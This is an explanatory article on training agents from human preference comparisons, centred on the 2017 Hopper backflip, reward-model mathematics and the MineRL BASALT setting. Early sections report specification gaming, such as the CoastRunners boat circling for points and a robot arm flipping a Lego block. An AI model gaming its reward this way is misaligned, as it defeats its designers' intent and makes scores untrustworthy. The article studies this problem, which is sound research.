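# Tasks without reward functions: the learned backflip and the MineRL BASALT benchmark

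## Recognising success without being able to define it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, using a number that measures how well each try went. In a board game or an arcade game, this number comes from the rules or the screen. Most tasks that people want done have no such number, but a person can often tell whether an attempt went well by watching it. Two projects have become the standard examples of how to handle such tasks. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot learned to backflip from a person's judgements of short videos. BASALT, a competition first held in 2021, set its entrants open-ended tasks in the video game Minecraft.

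*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a robot that has to clean a table. The *agent* is the program that controls the robot. At every step it receives an observation, such as a camera image and the angles of the joints, and sends back an action, such as how hard to drive each motor. Its *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. The *reward function* is a program that assigns a number to each moment of the behaviour. Training gradually changes the policy to increase the total of those numbers, usually with later moments counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

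A programmer writing a reward function can only use what the sensors deliver, and no sensor directly measures whether a table is clean. The programmer might settle for counting the patches of the camera image that look like bare wood, but that count goes up both when the robot wipes away crumbs and when it shoves the plates onto the floor. A reward for cleaning a whole room is even harder to write. In *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, Lindner and Shah (2021) ask whether a business card with gum on it is rubbish or a keepsake, and whether the clothes on the floor belong in the wash or in the closet. They add that even after somebody has settled such questions, turning the answers into a reward takes real work.

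### The boat that circled for points

The best-known example of a faulty reward comes from a game that already had a score. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take its goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for getting round the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect racing performance well enough, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

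The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, without needing to finish.

The learning algorithm had worked well here. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title as the name for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without the intended outcome. Another of its examples is a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The arm was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over. To rule that out, the designer has to add that the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face must line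 up with the top of the blue block. Such a condition is easy to forget, and a better learning algorithm makes the omission more serious because it is more likely to find an odd solution that a weaker one would have missed.

Sources disagree slightly about what the CoastRunners points were. Krakovna and colleagues call them a shaping reward, a bonus that a designer gives along the way to make learning easier. OpenAI describes them as the game's own score, which its researchers used unchanged. The score was therefore a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal and can diverge from it. When people played, the score had matched the goal closely enough that nobody at OpenAI foresaw the problem.

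People can write a decent reward for racing. Researchers at Sony AI wrote one for the driving game Gran Turismo and used it to train an agent that outraced champion players (Mathewson, 2024, *The Reward Problem*). They rewarded progress along the track and penalised leaving it, hitting a wall or losing traction. When they watched the result, they saw that an agent behind a fast opponent would just follow it and collect its progress reward in safety, so they added a reward for overtaking. The reward function is hand-written code, but a good part of its content came from people watching behaviour and disliking it. A person's verdict on behaviour they have watched is a *judgement*, and at Sony AI a programmer turned the judgements into code.

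### A definition or a piece of evidence

The organisers of BASALT also start from CoastRunners. In *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) argue that the fundamental problem, which goes beyond that particular score, is that a learning system uses its reward function as the "single source of truth" about the best behaviour in any situation that could arise. The person who wrote the function was thinking of a few situations. The function is evidence about what that person wants, and it may be flawed or incomplete.

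This diagnosis comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which explains it with the example of an engineer called Alice. Alice wants a robot that drives to a target quickly and keeps off the grass where it can. She expects lawns and dirt paths, tests the robot on them, and writes a reward function that works there. If the robot then encounters lava, it may well drive straight in, because her reward function has no sensible value for lava.

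If Alice had written a reward function with a heavy penalty for lava, the robot would have behaved in exactly the same way on her test ground, which has no lava. So leaving the penalty out is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. A robot can infer this if it treats her reward function as evidence of what she wants and has information about where she tested it, but not if it treats the function as the definition of its goal.

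Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm. It assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind, and uses the written function to infer how likely each candidate is to be the true one. The agent then plans for the worst case among the plausible candidates. In small simulated grid worlds, these agents ran into lava less often than agents that took the written reward literally.

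These experiments give the algorithm fairly modest support. The researchers drew the faulty rewards at random or set them by hand, rather than having people design them. The method also handled only rewards that are weighted sums of features, and a robot this cautious avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as the paper's giant pot of gold, as well as dangerous ones like lava. The diagnosis seems to me much better supported than the remedy, because it requires only that two different reward functions can produce the same behaviour everywhere the designer looked.

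The BASALT organisers accept the diagnosis, but they want to give people more ways to communicate what they mean rather than try to improve the written reward.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and labels

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, survey these channels and find a common form in them. Whatever a person does to inform an agent, the person has picked it from a set of options, and is more likely to pick an option the better it is by the reward they have in mind:

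$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta\, r(c')}}$$

Here *c* is the option that the person picks, *r(c)* is the intended reward of the behaviour that the option stands for, and the sum runs over all the options. The number β measures how reliably the person picks options with higher reward. If there are two options whose rewards differ by 1, the person picks the better one about 73 percent of the time when β is 1 and about 95 percent of the time when β is 3. An agent that observes the choice can use the formula to work out which reward functions would have made that choice likely.

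What differs between channels is mainly the set of options:

- In a *comparison*, a person watches two clips or videos and says which is better, or that they are equal. (A *clip* is a short stretch of behaviour, shown as video.) The options are the two things on the screen.
- A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task, with the actions taken. The options are all the other things the person could have done.
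- A *label* is a verdict on one item at a time: a score for a single attempt, or a plain good or bad.
- A written reward function fits the scheme as well. The options are the other functions that the designer might have written.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to get past a rug. If a person compares two paths to the goal, one across the rug and one around it, and prefers the path around, that rules out every reward function on which walking on the rug is good. It leaves open whether reaching the goal matters, since both paths reach it. A demonstration of the walk around the rug rules out more, because the demonstrator could also have stopped short of the goal, or grazed the rug and dirtied it, and did neither. So one demonstration can carry more information than one comparison. But nobody observes the demonstrator's options, so the agent's designer has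 to assume what they were, and a wrong assumption leads to wrong conclusions about the reward.

Which of these channels can be used depends on the task. A demonstration needs someone who can do the task with the agent's body and controls. People can do this in CoastRunners, and OpenAI suggests that an agent that imitated human players would have headed for the finish line as they do. But Christiano and colleagues point out that a person may be unable to demonstrate the behaviour at all when the robot has many joints and a shape very different from ours. Most people can scramble an egg, but doing it by setting the torque on each motor of a robot arm would be much harder. Even when a person can demonstrate the task, an agent that imitates them typically does not end up much better than they are, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) note in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*.

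Comparisons and labels require less of the person, who only has to watch and judge behaviour, but they need an agent or a person already producing that behaviour. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Neither comparisons nor labels can replace the reward function directly, because an agent may practise for thousands of hours and nobody can watch all of it. Christiano and colleagues therefore used a *reward model*, a neural network that learns to predict human comparisons and whose output serves as the reward. Comparisons can also be used to rank finished agents against each other, in which case no agent has to learn from them.

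These approaches depend on success being easy to judge, which can mean two things. Krakovna and colleagues write that it is often easier to evaluate an outcome than to *specify* it. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to *produce* it. An outcome can be hard to specify but easy to produce. Most adults can tie a shoelace and recognise a tied one, but would struggle to define the task in terms of camera pixels, so demonstrations may be enough. The tasks that depend on judgements are those where a person can recognise success but can neither define nor demonstrate it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that they are making an assumption, and that it fails when the answer is just yes or no, because checking such an answer is no easier than coming up with it.

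### What "no reward function" can mean

When researchers say that a task has no reward function, they may mean that nobody can write one, that any reward function they write will miss part of the goal, or that they could write a good one but judging the behaviour takes less effort. People easily confuse these claims, and different evidence counts for and against each.

None of them denies that a suitable function exists in the mathematical sense. Leike and colleagues argue that one must exist as long as acceptable behaviour is possible. For example, it could give 1 to every acceptable course of events and 0 to all others. But running that function on a computer requires a program that can tell which courses of events are acceptable, a judgement the person was making by eye.

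The boldest claim is that nobody can write the reward function. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) come close to it in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, where they say they wanted to recreate a common real-world situation in which reward functions are useless because "they are too hard to write down". Leike and colleagues say more cautiously that some intentions *may* lack a simple, crisp formalisation. A single working reward function would refute the claim for a given task, but the lack of one supports it only to the extent that competent people have tried to write one, and often there is little sign that anyone has.

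The claim that a written reward misses part of the goal accepts that some reward can be written. Shah and colleagues also make this claim in the BASALT proposal, where they expect any hard-coded reward in a realistic setting to be "at best, a rough proxy for what we actually want". The CoastRunners boat is an example. Testing the claim requires training an agent on the written reward and having people watch what it does. How much the missing part matters depends on the purpose. The boat's behaviour is not a problem for someone who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a score.

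The claim that judging is cheaper is about hours and money. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours of human work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day of computing. They don't give the other figure we'd need, which is the cost of having a competent programmer write and debug a reward for the same behaviour. Mathewson has no figure either, but he argues that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if every new goal takes a lot of human effort to turn into a reward, and he quotes the Gran Turismo researchers on how much time they spent working out what to change. Unlike the other two claims, this one depends on who writes the reward. Judging may save a newcomer a lot of work on a task for which someone who knows the simulator well could code a reward in an afternoon.

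Christiano and colleagues present the backflip as a task for which no reward function was available, and the BASALT organisers designed their Minecraft tasks to have none. The cases below are grouped by which of the three claims holds for them, and a case can move to another group once somebody tries to write the program.

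## The backflip learned from 900 comparisons

The 2017 experiment used the Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg that moves in two dimensions. It can hop along a line and tip forwards or backwards, but it can't fall sideways. The simulation runs in MuJoCo, a program that models the physics of jointed bodies. Controlling the Hopper is a fairly small problem, since at every step the policy receives 11 numbers describing the body's state and outputs three that drive the joints (Gandhi, Oates and colleagues, 2019, *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*).

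The standard Hopper task rewards an agent for hopping forward, but has no reward for a backflip. Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. A person compared 900 pairs of clips to train it, which took less than an hour. The agent collected about 70 hours of experience during training, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), but the simulation ran much faster than real time.

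Answering 900 queries in under an hour leaves less than four seconds for each on average, in line with the three to five seconds that contractors needed on the paper's other tasks. Each clip lasted 1.5 seconds, so 900 pairs add up to 45 minutes of video, about 1 percent of the 70 hours. Christiano and colleagues put the share of behaviour that people reviewed at about 0.1 percent in the conference version of the paper and at less than 1 percent in another version. Both figures cover all the experiments, and the share for the backflip was higher.

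### From random movement to a flip

The policy starts with random network weights, so the Hopper moves at random. A program shows a person two clips of this movement side by side, and the person can answer that the left one is better, that the right one is better, that it's a tie, or that they can't tell. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, describe the job as picking the clip that best shows steps towards the goal. Neither clip is likely to contain a backflip at this stage, but the body may rotate a little further backwards in one of them.

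The reward model learns to predict such answers. It takes a single observation and the action that goes with it, and outputs a number. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that the Hopper collects more of the predicted reward, and the person then compares new clips from the changed policy. Once the Hopper rotates reliably, the clips will differ in other ways, such as whether it lands on its foot or its head, and the person's answers can start to distinguish those cases too.

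Acting, judging and fitting happen at the same time. While the person decides, the Hopper keeps training with the current reward model.

Christiano and colleagues asked more questions early on than later. A quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy. The backflip run used the same settings as the paper's standard robotics tasks, so that makes about 225 of the 900. The same proportion turns up in RL-Teacher, the code that OpenAI released for the method, where the example command asks for 175 comparisons before training starts, a quarter of the 700 that the standard robotics tasks used. After this initial batch, the rate of questions fell in proportion to

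$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

where *T* is the number of simulated frames so far. After two million frames the person got questions at half the original rate, and after six million at a quarter of it. The early answers make the reward model usable from the start, and the later ones let it keep up as the Hopper gets into situations that a random policy never reaches.

The researchers also had to remove some hints from the simulator. In the standard version of tasks like this one, an attempt ends when the robot falls over. An agent can learn from this alone that falling is bad, and a rule against tipping over would get in the way of learning a backflip. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed these endings from all their robotics tasks, so that the comparisons were the agent's only guidance about what to do. They also removed the usual penalty for driving the joints hard,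 because a person watching a video can't see how much force a motor is using.

The researchers trained the policy with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far a single update can change the policy. They wanted a method that would still work when the reward model, and so the predicted reward, changed. They discounted rewards by half a percent per step, so a reward about 138 steps away counted half as much as an immediate one. They also gave the agent a small bonus for varying its actions. An agent that settles too early on movements the current reward model scores highly may never try those that a later model, trained on more comparisons, would score highly.

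### Turning answers into a reward

The person judges whole clips, but the reward model assigns numbers to single moments. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted rewards over each clip and assume that the clip with the higher sum is more likely to win. Write σ¹ for the left clip, σ² for the right one, and $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the predicted reward of the observation and action at moment *t*. The predicted probability that the person prefers the left clip is

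$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

This is the choice formula from Jeon and colleagues with two options and β set to 1. Statisticians call it the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Here it compares clips in much the same way as the closely related Elo system compares chess players, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

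Suppose the left clip shows the Hopper rotating backwards and the right one shows it toppling forwards, and the predicted rewards add up to 2.0 for the left clip and 0.5 for the right. Then the formula gives

$$\frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0} + e^{0.5}} = \frac{7.39}{7.39 + 1.65} \approx 0.82$$

The probability depends only on the difference of 1.5 between the two sums. Sums of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability, so no number of comparisons can determine the reward's zero point. The researchers set it by convention, shifting and scaling the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

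The plain formula has a weakness, which is that it treats people as almost infallible when the difference between two clips is large. But people press the wrong key now and then however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers are random, with left and right equally likely. In the example, the predicted probability drops to

$$0.9 \times 0.82 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.79$$

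With this allowance the prediction can never rise above 0.95 or fall below 0.05.

Training the reward model means adjusting it so that its predictions match the answers. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single comparison is

$$-\mu(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] - \mu(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1]$$

and the total loss is the sum of this over all comparisons so far. The pair of numbers μ(1) and μ(2) records the answer. It is 1 and 0 if the person preferred the left clip, 0 and 1 if they preferred the right one, and ½ and ½ for a tie. If they answered "can't tell", the program leaves the pair out of the database. With natural logarithms, the example works out as follows.

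| Answer | μ(1), μ(2) | Loss, plain formula | Loss, with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left is better | 1, 0 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Right is better | 0, 1 | 1.70 | 1.54 |
| Tie | ½, ½ | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Can't tell | none | not counted | not counted |

The loss is small for an expected answer and large for a surprising one. Training changes the predicted rewards to reduce the loss, and with the plain formula the strength of the push equals the gap between the answer and the prediction. If the person prefers the left clip, the push is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18, and it widens the difference between the sums. If they prefer the right clip, a push of 0.82 narrows the difference, and enough such answers will reverse it. A tie means the prediction should have been 0.5, so a push of 0.32 also narrows the difference.

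The allowance for random answers matters most when the sums are far apart. If they differ by 10 and the person hits the wrong key, the plain formula gives a loss of 10, about as much as 50 expected answers in the example combined. With the allowance, the loss stays at about 3 however much larger the difference gets, so one slip can't do much damage to a reward model that was otherwise right.

The loss doesn't indicate which part of a clip the person liked. If the left clip wins, the loss pushes up the predicted reward for every moment in it equally, including moments when the Hopper was just standing still. The useful moments become distinguishable only over many comparisons. Standing still will appear in losing clips about as often as in winning ones, so the pushes up and down roughly cancel out, while backward rotation appears mostly in winning clips, so its predicted reward rises.

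Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, object to this part of the method because it assumes that a moment's value doesn't depend on what came before it and that people weigh all the moments of a clip equally. Neither assumption is very plausible for somebody watching a video, where an early event affects how a viewer sees a later one and a single striking moment can decide the verdict. The paper proposes a reward model that takes the preceding moments into account and learns how much weight to give each moment.

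They tested it on recorded behaviour of the Hopper and of a two-legged robot called the Walker, using real human comparisons. On a normalised scale where higher is better, agents averaged 62 when trained with the conventional reward model and 84 when trained with either the new one or the tasks' own reward. Most of that gap came from one of the two Hopper datasets, where the scores were 12 and 85. The conventional model did about as well as the new one on both Walker datasets. The assumptions seem to be harmless in some settings and very damaging in others, and it isn't obvious beforehand which settings will be affected.

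They probably do little harm for a single backflip. The Hopper's observation includes how fast its body is rotating, so a reward for one moment at a time can favour backward rotation, and the backflip reward that OpenAI wrote by hand works the same way. But Kim and colleagues also taught the Hopper a double backflip, from 300 human queries, and that reward has to depend on how many rotations the robot has already completed, which can't be determined from a single moment.

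### Three reward models and the choice of pairs

The reward model for the robotics tasks was a small network with two layers of 64 units. With 14 inputs, 11 for the Hopper's state and three for its action, it has a little over 5,000 adjustable weights. There are far more weights than answers, so the network could easily memorise the answers without learning anything that applies to new clips.

Christiano and colleagues took several precautions against this. They trained three reward models instead of one, each on its own set of comparisons drawn at random from the database with replacement, so that some comparisons occurred several times and others not at all. They also held back 1/e of the data, about 37 percent, to test each model on answers it hadn't trained on. They adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep the loss on the held-back answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the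 training answers. A higher ratio suggests that the model is memorising and needs a stronger penalty, while at a lower one it can fit the answers more closely. Finally, they put the three models' outputs on a common scale and averaged them. The policy trained on this average.

The researchers also used the three models to choose which clips to show. For every pair that the person would see, the program drew about ten candidate pairs, had each model predict the person's answer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. For example, if the models put the chance of "left is better" at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair and at 0.82, 0.80 and 0.78 for another, the person sees the first pair. At least two of the models must be wrong about that pair, so the answer will help to correct them. An answer on the second pair would probably just confirm what the models already predict.

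This method is crude. If all three models predict 0.5, the variation is zero and the program skips the pair, even though the person's answer is uncertain. Little is lost if the two clips are equally good, but they might instead show something that none of the models has learned about yet.

Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation and report that on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) tried it again in *PEBBLE*, a later algorithm for learning from comparisons, alongside a variant that picks the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. Both beat random choice at training a four-legged robot to walk, but neither helped on two simpler walking and running tasks. The Hopper is also a simple robot, so the choice of pairs may not have contributed much to the backflip, but nobody trained the backflip without the method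 to check.

### What 900 answers can carry

OpenAI describes the judgements as 900 bits of feedback. A bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers, so 900 two-way choices carry at most 900 bits. That is about 113 bytes, the size of a plain-text sentence with 113 letters and spaces.

In practice the answers carry less. An answer carries a full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If the chance that the person prefers the left clip is 0.82, the answer carries 0.69 bits on average, and if the chance is 0.99, only 0.08. This is another reason not to ask about pairs where the preference is easy to predict. Mistakes reduce the amount further. If one answer in ten is random, one in twenty is wrong. An answer with that error rate can carry at most 0.71 bits, which limits 900 answers to about 640 bits.

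The tie button raises the maximum amount of information the answers can carry. A choice between three answers can carry up to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so 900 answers could carry about 1,430 bits. To reach that maximum, the person would have to call a tie a third of the time, and the ties would have to reflect real equality between the clips. Someone who called a tie every time would convey nothing. Christiano and colleagues found ties informative as long as they weren't too common. The program discards "can't tell" answers, so the reward model learns nothing from them. "900 bits" is best read as a count of answers, and OpenAI gives that count as "around 900" in one place and "under 1000" in another.

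All of these figures are tiny compared with what the Hopper had to learn. A policy has to control three joints many times a second and cope with whatever position the robot is in, and no one could describe how to do that in 113 bytes. But the comparisons only had to convey which behaviour was better, and the policy learned how to produce it through 70 hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues likewise describe their approach as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour.

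### Why comparisons and not scores

Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores mainly for their consistency. Lee and colleagues likewise write that people struggle to put a reliable value on a piece of an agent's behaviour. Scores do seem to convey more, because if a person gives one clip a 7 and another a 4, we know which is better and also by how much.

Someone scoring backflip clips might change their standard as the Hopper improves. In the first ten minutes, a half rotation that ends on the head may be the best clip they have seen, and they might give it an 8. Half an hour later, when the Hopper is landing on its foot, they might give the same clip a 3, and the reward model would have to fit both scores. Comparisons avoid this problem because "better than the other one" means the same thing throughout the session.

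Neither paper measured how consistent people are, but Christiano and colleagues did measure a different advantage of comparisons. They ran ablations, experiments that change or remove one component of a system at a time. In place of a person, they used a *synthetic labeller*, a program that answers by consulting a known reward function. In one version, the program reported the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that total. In the normal version, it reported only which of two clips had the higher total. On the robotics tasks, with 700 labels and results averaged over five runs, comparisons worked much better than exact totals.

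This result is surprising because the scores contained no errors and strictly more information than the comparisons. The researchers attribute it to the enormous variation in the size of rewards on these tasks. Training a model to predict exact totals mostly reduces its errors on the largest ones, where errors are penalized most, whereas a comparison only requires getting the order right. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced all rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better. So the advantage of comparisons seems to depend on the scale of the scores. The result isn't evidence about scores from 1 to 5, which can't vary that much.

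Gandhi and colleagues used such a scale. Their judges saw a clip of the Hopper next to the matching clip from a video of a backflip and rated how similar the two were, from 1 to 5. With 350 ratings, their agent did more backflips than an agent they trained on 350 comparisons with the 2017 method. This shows that people can teach a backflip by rating when they have a fixed example to rate against, which keeps their standard from drifting. It doesn't show that ratings are better than comparisons, because only the agent trained on ratings could also use the example video.

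### Why clips and not single frames

A person has to see the Hopper move to tell a good backflip from a forward flip or a fall onto its head. If Christiano and colleagues had asked people to compare two still images instead, an image of the Hopper upside down might have come from any of the three.

The ablations show that this isn't the whole explanation. Their labels were synthetic, made by a program that looks up rewards and doesn't need to interpret images. Yet when the researchers cut the clips to a single step on the robotics tasks, performance differed greatly, and they estimate that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Lee and colleagues, who also used a synthetic labeller, found that longer clips gave a more useful signal than single steps on their four-legged robot. They suggest that longer clips provide more context for learning the reward.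 Part of the reason may be that each answer about a clip gives information about many steps at once, since 1.5 seconds on the robotics tasks contained 15 to 60 steps, depending on the task.

Longer clips take more of the person's time. Christiano and colleagues found that a longer clip helps more per clip but less per frame. People needed a while to understand very short clips, so making those slightly longer added almost no time. Beyond a certain length, the time people needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers tried to choose the shortest clips for which this was true, and used clips of one to two seconds in all their experiments, with 1.5 seconds for robotics.

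Clips of 1.5 seconds suit a backflip well because the interesting part is short enough for one clip to show most of it. Judging from such clips whether someone is building a good house would be much harder, since most of them would show a person placing a block or walking to fetch one.

### What earlier researchers had done

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their basic approach is that of Riad Akrour and colleagues, who in 2012 and 2014 published systems that learned a reward from a person's preferences and then optimised it. Akrour's group worked on small problems, and the continuous ones had four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features a programmer had chosen in advance. Such a system needs few answers from the person because it only has to find a handful of weights, but someone has to know beforehand which features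 matter.

Akrour's group also asked people to compare entire attempts instead of short clips. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, using less than ten times as much human time.

Christiano and colleagues took the method of asking about short clips from Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, who proposed it in 2012. Wilson's group assumed that the person had a target policy in mind and preferred whichever clip came closer to it, and again a programmer supplied the features. The "person" in their experiments was a program that answered according to the model they were fitting, so they never tested the method on real human judgement. They also assumed that they could put the system into any state. Christiano's group couldn't do that, so their two clips usually begin from different situations, and one may look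 better just because the Hopper started in a better position. For the other tasks, they addressed this by instructing contractors to judge only what happens in the clip.

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had worked with real people. In their system, TAMER, a trainer watches the agent and signals whether its current behaviour is good or bad. TAMER also learns a model of the trainer's reward, but Knox and Stone used it on much simpler tasks, where an agent can learn the right behaviour quickly. In some other systems of the time, the agent learned only while a person was giving feedback, so someone would have had to watch for 70 hours to teach it the backflip.

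The 2017 work was therefore new mostly in its scale. Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-picked features with a neural network that works directly from observations and actions, and combined it with the reinforcement learning algorithms of the day. To make this work, they trained with several reward models and ran processes in parallel. They describe their physics tasks as having dozens of degrees of freedom, compared with Akrour's four. The Hopper is among the simpler robots in the set, with three joints to drive, so the backflip is better evidence that the method can teach a behaviour nobody had written a reward for than that it can control a complicated body.

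### Who judged the flips, and who counted them

One of the paper's authors, or several taking turns, spent just under an hour giving feedback on the backflip. The authors also gave the feedback on the paper's other new behaviours, while contractors who knew neither the robots nor the algorithm gave it on most of the standard robotics tasks. The authors' printed instructions for contractors include an entry for the Hopper, but it is about moving to the right, not backflips.

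The public announcements make this unclear. The 2017 post by Leike and colleagues mentions backflips in the same sentence as the claim that 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert can be enough, so a reader could easily conclude that a layperson taught the Hopper to flip. An author, however, knows that the reward model scores one moment at a time and needs judgments about partial progress to guide the Hopper beyond random movement. Someone who pressed "tie" for the first 200 pairs because both clips looked hopeless would give the model almost no information to learn from.

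Toloka's *Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* describes a later attempt in which crowd workers, after a short training session, compared clips of the Hopper to teach it to flip. The run had a budget of 9,000 comparisons, ten times the 2017 figure. This is weak evidence that novices need that many, because the author picked pairs at random and doesn't seem to have tried a smaller number. Toloka sells crowd work, and the only evidence it offers for the result is a video.

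Christiano and colleagues explain that, with no reward function for the original backflip, they could only state the goal in words, have a person evaluate the behaviour against it, and publish a video. They write that the agent performs the backflip consistently, but they don't report what share of attempts landed upright or how many times they repeated the training. The video shows a backflip, but it can't show whether another training run would have worked too. This is a real concern because they found training on learned rewards less stable than ordinary reinforcement learning on their standard tasks.

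Lee and colleagues reported a Hopper backflip from only 50 queries, using one-second clips. Their agent first explores without any feedback, seeking unfamiliar situations, so that the first clips a person sees have some variety. It also keeps all its past experience and recalculates the rewards whenever the reward model changes, whereas the algorithms used in 2017 learn only from fresh experience. Both changes plausibly save many queries, and they did so in tests with a synthetic labeller. For the backflip itself, the comparison of 50 with 900 is rough because the researchers again judged the result themselves, the evidence is again a video, and neither team established how few queries would have been enough.

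Gandhi and colleagues reran the 2017 method on the Hopper with 350 comparisons, favouring as many backflips as possible in eight seconds, and counted the flips in the agent's best attempt by hand. That agent managed one flip, while the agents they trained with similarity ratings and with a written reward each managed two. One flip in eight seconds falls well short of the continuous sequence in the 2017 video, but the rerun had fewer than half as many comparisons to learn from as the original, and 200 of the 350 came from a policy that was still moving at random.

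## Backflips from a written reward

Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was "unclear how to hand-engineer a reward function" for the backflip and their other new behaviours. OpenAI's post on the same work, which Christiano co-wrote, includes a hand-written backflip reward in a footnote. It took two hours to write, and a Hopper trained on it does backflips. The claim that nobody can write a reward for the backflip was therefore always false. The paper itself said only that it was unclear how to write one, and its remark also covered behaviours such as driving with the flow of traffic in a video game.

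The weaker claims still hold. The footnote calls the resulting flip "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from comparisons, which suggests that the code misses part of the goal. Writing the reward also took two hours, longer than the comparisons took. How much these points matter depends partly on what the code rewards.

### What the code rewards

The function gives each moment the reward

$$r = s \times (1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,m + 0.05\,b)$$

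The four quantities come from the Hopper's observation and its three motor commands:

- *s* is the speed at which the torso rotates backwards. It is negative when the torso rotates forwards.
- *h* is the height of the torso.
- *m* measures how hard the motors work. For each joint, the code multiplies the motor command by the speed at which the joint is turning, then adds up the three products. The sum is positive when the motors push the joints the way they are already moving, and negative when they brake them.
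- *b* is the speed at which the robot travels backwards.

Only spin earns reward by itself. A Hopper that jumps high without rotating gets none, because the formula multiplies the bracket by the spin, which is zero. Height, effort and backward travel only increase the reward for a given spin.

As an invented example, suppose the Hopper rotates backwards at 5 radians (about four fifths of a turn) per second, both when it rolls along the ground and when it flips high in the air. Suppose also that motor effort and backward travel are zero in both cases.

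| | Low roll | High flip |
|---|---|---|
| Backward spin (radians per second) | 5 | 5 |
| Height of the torso (metres) | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Value of the bracket | 1.09 | 1.45 |
| Reward for the moment | 5.45 | 7.25 |

The roll earns 75 percent of the flip's reward. It would still earn 69 percent with the torso at ground level, and a roll that spins just over a third faster than the flip earns more than the flip. But someone who asked for a backflip would hardly ever prefer the roll.

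Effort can matter more than height. If *m* is 6 during the flip, the bracket rises from 1.45 to 2.05, and the roll keeps only 53 percent. Two extra metres of height would add the same amount to the bracket, while travelling backwards at 2 metres per second adds 0.1. OpenAI doesn't explain the terms or their weights, but pushing hard off the ground takes a lot of motor work, so the effort term may be what gets the Hopper into the air.

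The code doesn't use the torso's angle, although the Hopper's observation includes it, and it has no term for the foot touching the ground. So it doesn't directly reward completing a turn or landing upright, which are both part of the behaviour that Christiano and colleagues describe.

The Hopper probably lands on its foot anyway because it can then jump again and earn more reward. Spin multiplied by time is an angle, so the total reward for an attempt is roughly the angle the torso has turned backwards, weighted by the bracket. A Hopper that lands on its head and stays there therefore earns nothing more. Landing upright is useful only as long as the agent finds no easier way to keep turning.

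The multiplication also lets a Hopper earn reward without turning over, because rotating forwards loses less reward when the torso is low. With the numbers above, a Hopper that rocks backwards while high and forwards while low gains 7.25 and loses 5.45, for a net reward of 1.80. Flipping for the same two moments would earn 14.50, so a good learning algorithm should prefer flipping, and none of the experiments below reports a Hopper that rocked.

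### How much the code misses

OpenAI's evidence that the flip is less elegant is two animations, one for each reward. The people who made both also judged them, and the post doesn't mention asking anyone else.

Gandhi and colleagues also used a written reward to train one of the three agents they compared and to score each agent's best attempt. The reward came from Christiano and colleagues and is presumably the one in the footnote.

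| What the agent learned from | Human answers | Points on the written reward | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward | none | 19,860 | 2 |
| Ratings of similarity to a video | 350 | 3,365 | 2 |
| Comparisons | 350 | 2,064 | 1 |

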